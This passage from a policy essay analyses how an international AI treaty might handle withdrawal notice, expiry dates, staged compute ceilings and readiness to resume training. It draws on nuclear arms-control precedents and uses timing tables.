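| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
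| New START, 2010 | 10 years, extended by 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended participation in 2023, and the treaty has expired |

A notice period protects the remaining parties only if the departing state still needs time to prepare when it gives notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it argued that only one day of notice was left. By then it had a reactor and years of experience with plutonium. Many NPT members still do not accept that it left legally.

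Governments may also hesitate to use an exit clause even when they have good reason to withdraw. In the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, written in 1963, military planners doubted that the United States could easily use even conclusive evidence of a Soviet violation to justify withdrawal. They expected some ambiguity in almost every case short of a flagrant breach. A right to withdraw is therefore less reassuring than it appears, unless a country has decided beforehand what evidence would justify using it.

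### Why an expiry date invites preparation

An expiry date avoids these arguments about evidence because everyone can tell when it has arrived. But Finke points out that developers who expected no renewal could spend the last part of the agreement preparing to expand. The parties might then have to restrict those preparations too, and that restriction would be harder to enforce. The date would also give companies and other interest groups an obvious time to lobby against renewal.

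Suppose an agreement lasts five years and a large data centre takes 16 months to build. A company that wants to start training as soon as the agreement ends has to begin construction by month 44. Its rivals can see the building site. If they build too, each new site makes renewal look less likely, and the agreement could lose much of its effect on planning more than a year before it ends.

American planning followed this logic in 1978, when President Carter's government was considering a complete nuclear test ban lasting three or five years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought three years less risky, provided that testing could resume afterwards, and wanted a programme of safeguards to guarantee the resumption. They also doubted that a temporary ban with an announced option to resume would persuade other countries to give up nuclear weapons.

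Finke would prefer to tie the limits to evidence that AI has become safe enough. Under his scheme, the parties would raise a ceiling on training compute in steps as they met agreed conditions. Gradual increases would reduce the reward for hoarding chips, because a company could not use them all at once.

Good conditions for lifting the limits are hard to write. The parties could rely on a council of experts, but governments may weigh the risks differently. They could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage one. They could require models to withstand attempts to misuse them. In one such trial, testers failed to break a safeguard on all ten test questions in about 3,000 hours, but several people managed it within five days after the developers opened the system to the public. Companies would also work to pass whatever test the treaty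 named, whether or not this made their models safer.

Because nobody yet knows the right conditions, Finke recommends an agreement in two stages:

1. Limits on training apply from the start and last five years.
2. During that time, a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing them, which must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
3. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
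4. A party may leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

Finke's idea of postponing the details comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members mainly to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI moves much faster, so he would start with the limits and postpone only the rules for relaxing them.

This plan solves only part of the problem. If the organisation made little progress, everyone would know the five-year deadline was approaching and could prepare for it. A party that wanted to end the agreement could do so by blocking every proposed condition and then refusing an extension. The limits would be more durable if they continued until the parties agreed to change them, but governments might then be less willing to sign.

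### When an outsider catches up

Finke includes a withdrawal clause mainly because of countries that have not signed. He imagines that NATO's members and China have signed, and that a country far behind them acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's ceiling and starts building a data centre. This would put it roughly level with the leading signatories, which would want to be free to move ahead before it finished. Without such an outsider, he would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

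His four months match the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, but a signatory also needs time to train a model after it leaves. To finish no later than the outsider, it needs

notice period + its own time to resume ≤ outsider's construction time + outsider's training time

The table assumes that the signatory gives notice on the day construction starts and that the outsider needs one month of training.

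| Outsider's construction time | Longest safe notice if the signatory needs 1 month to resume | If it needs 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | None |
| 16 months | 16 months | 11 months |

Four months' notice is therefore safe against the fastest outsider only if the signatory has stayed almost fully ready. A signatory that had let its readiness decline would need a shorter notice period, so the other signatories would get less warning when it left.

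The scenario is deliberately pessimistic. A country that had been far behind would also need experiments, good engineers and probably several attempts. The earlier estimate for a state that has to buy its chips was one to four years, which would usually leave time for the twelve months' notice in MIRI's draft. Finke also assumes that signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent a build-up of chips elsewhere. If signatories controlled the few factories that make advanced chips, they could stop the outsider without leaving the agreement.

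### Is readiness a danger or an insurance policy?

Governments want insurance, such as the ability to resume, before they give up something important. Kaplow argues in *Signing Away the Bomb* that they are reluctant to forgo nuclear weapons without assurances that others will comply, and the American military supported the 1963 test ban treaty only with safeguards. Gan's model of deterrence also depends on a threat to race, which is credible only if a country can restart quickly.

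The drawback is that each party that stays ready to resume, as insurance, gives the others less warning of a violation. In the earlier case, detection takes three months, a decision two and a response one. If the injured country chooses to restart its own programme, it can begin in month 5. If it tries to stop the violator directly, it finishes in month 6.

| Time each needs to train a prohibited model | Violator finishes | Injured country finishes if it restarts | Could a response stop the violator? |
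|---|---|---|---|
| Both need 2 months | Month 2 | Month 7 | No |
| Both need 12 months | Month 12 | Month 17 | Yes |
| Violator needs 2, injured country 12 | Month 2 | Month 17 | No |

When both countries are equally ready to resume, the one that kept to the agreement finishes five months after the violator, whether both are fast or slow. Slowing both down puts neither at a disadvantage to the other, and it gives them time to stop a violation. The worst case is unequal readiness, which the United States faced in 1961, when it needed nearly eight months to answer the Soviet atmospheric tests.

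This favours reducing readiness together in ways that both sides can verify, such as retiring training chips or limiting their production. Inspectors cannot yet check a promise to delete weights or disband research teams, so a country that kept such a promise could end up in the third row of the table. Until they can, governments have good reason to keep their researchers together on permitted work and their best weights in secure storage.

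How much readiness an agreement can allow also depends on how quickly a violation would do serious harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the 1963 treaty partly because they believed secret tests would barely change the balance of power. If a prohibited AI model gave its owner a decisive advantage within weeks, being able to restart would be of little use to the injured country, and the parties would need to make resumption slow for everyone. If the advantage took years to build, as with most nuclear tests, the parties could let each other stay fairly ready, and more governments would probably be willing to join.
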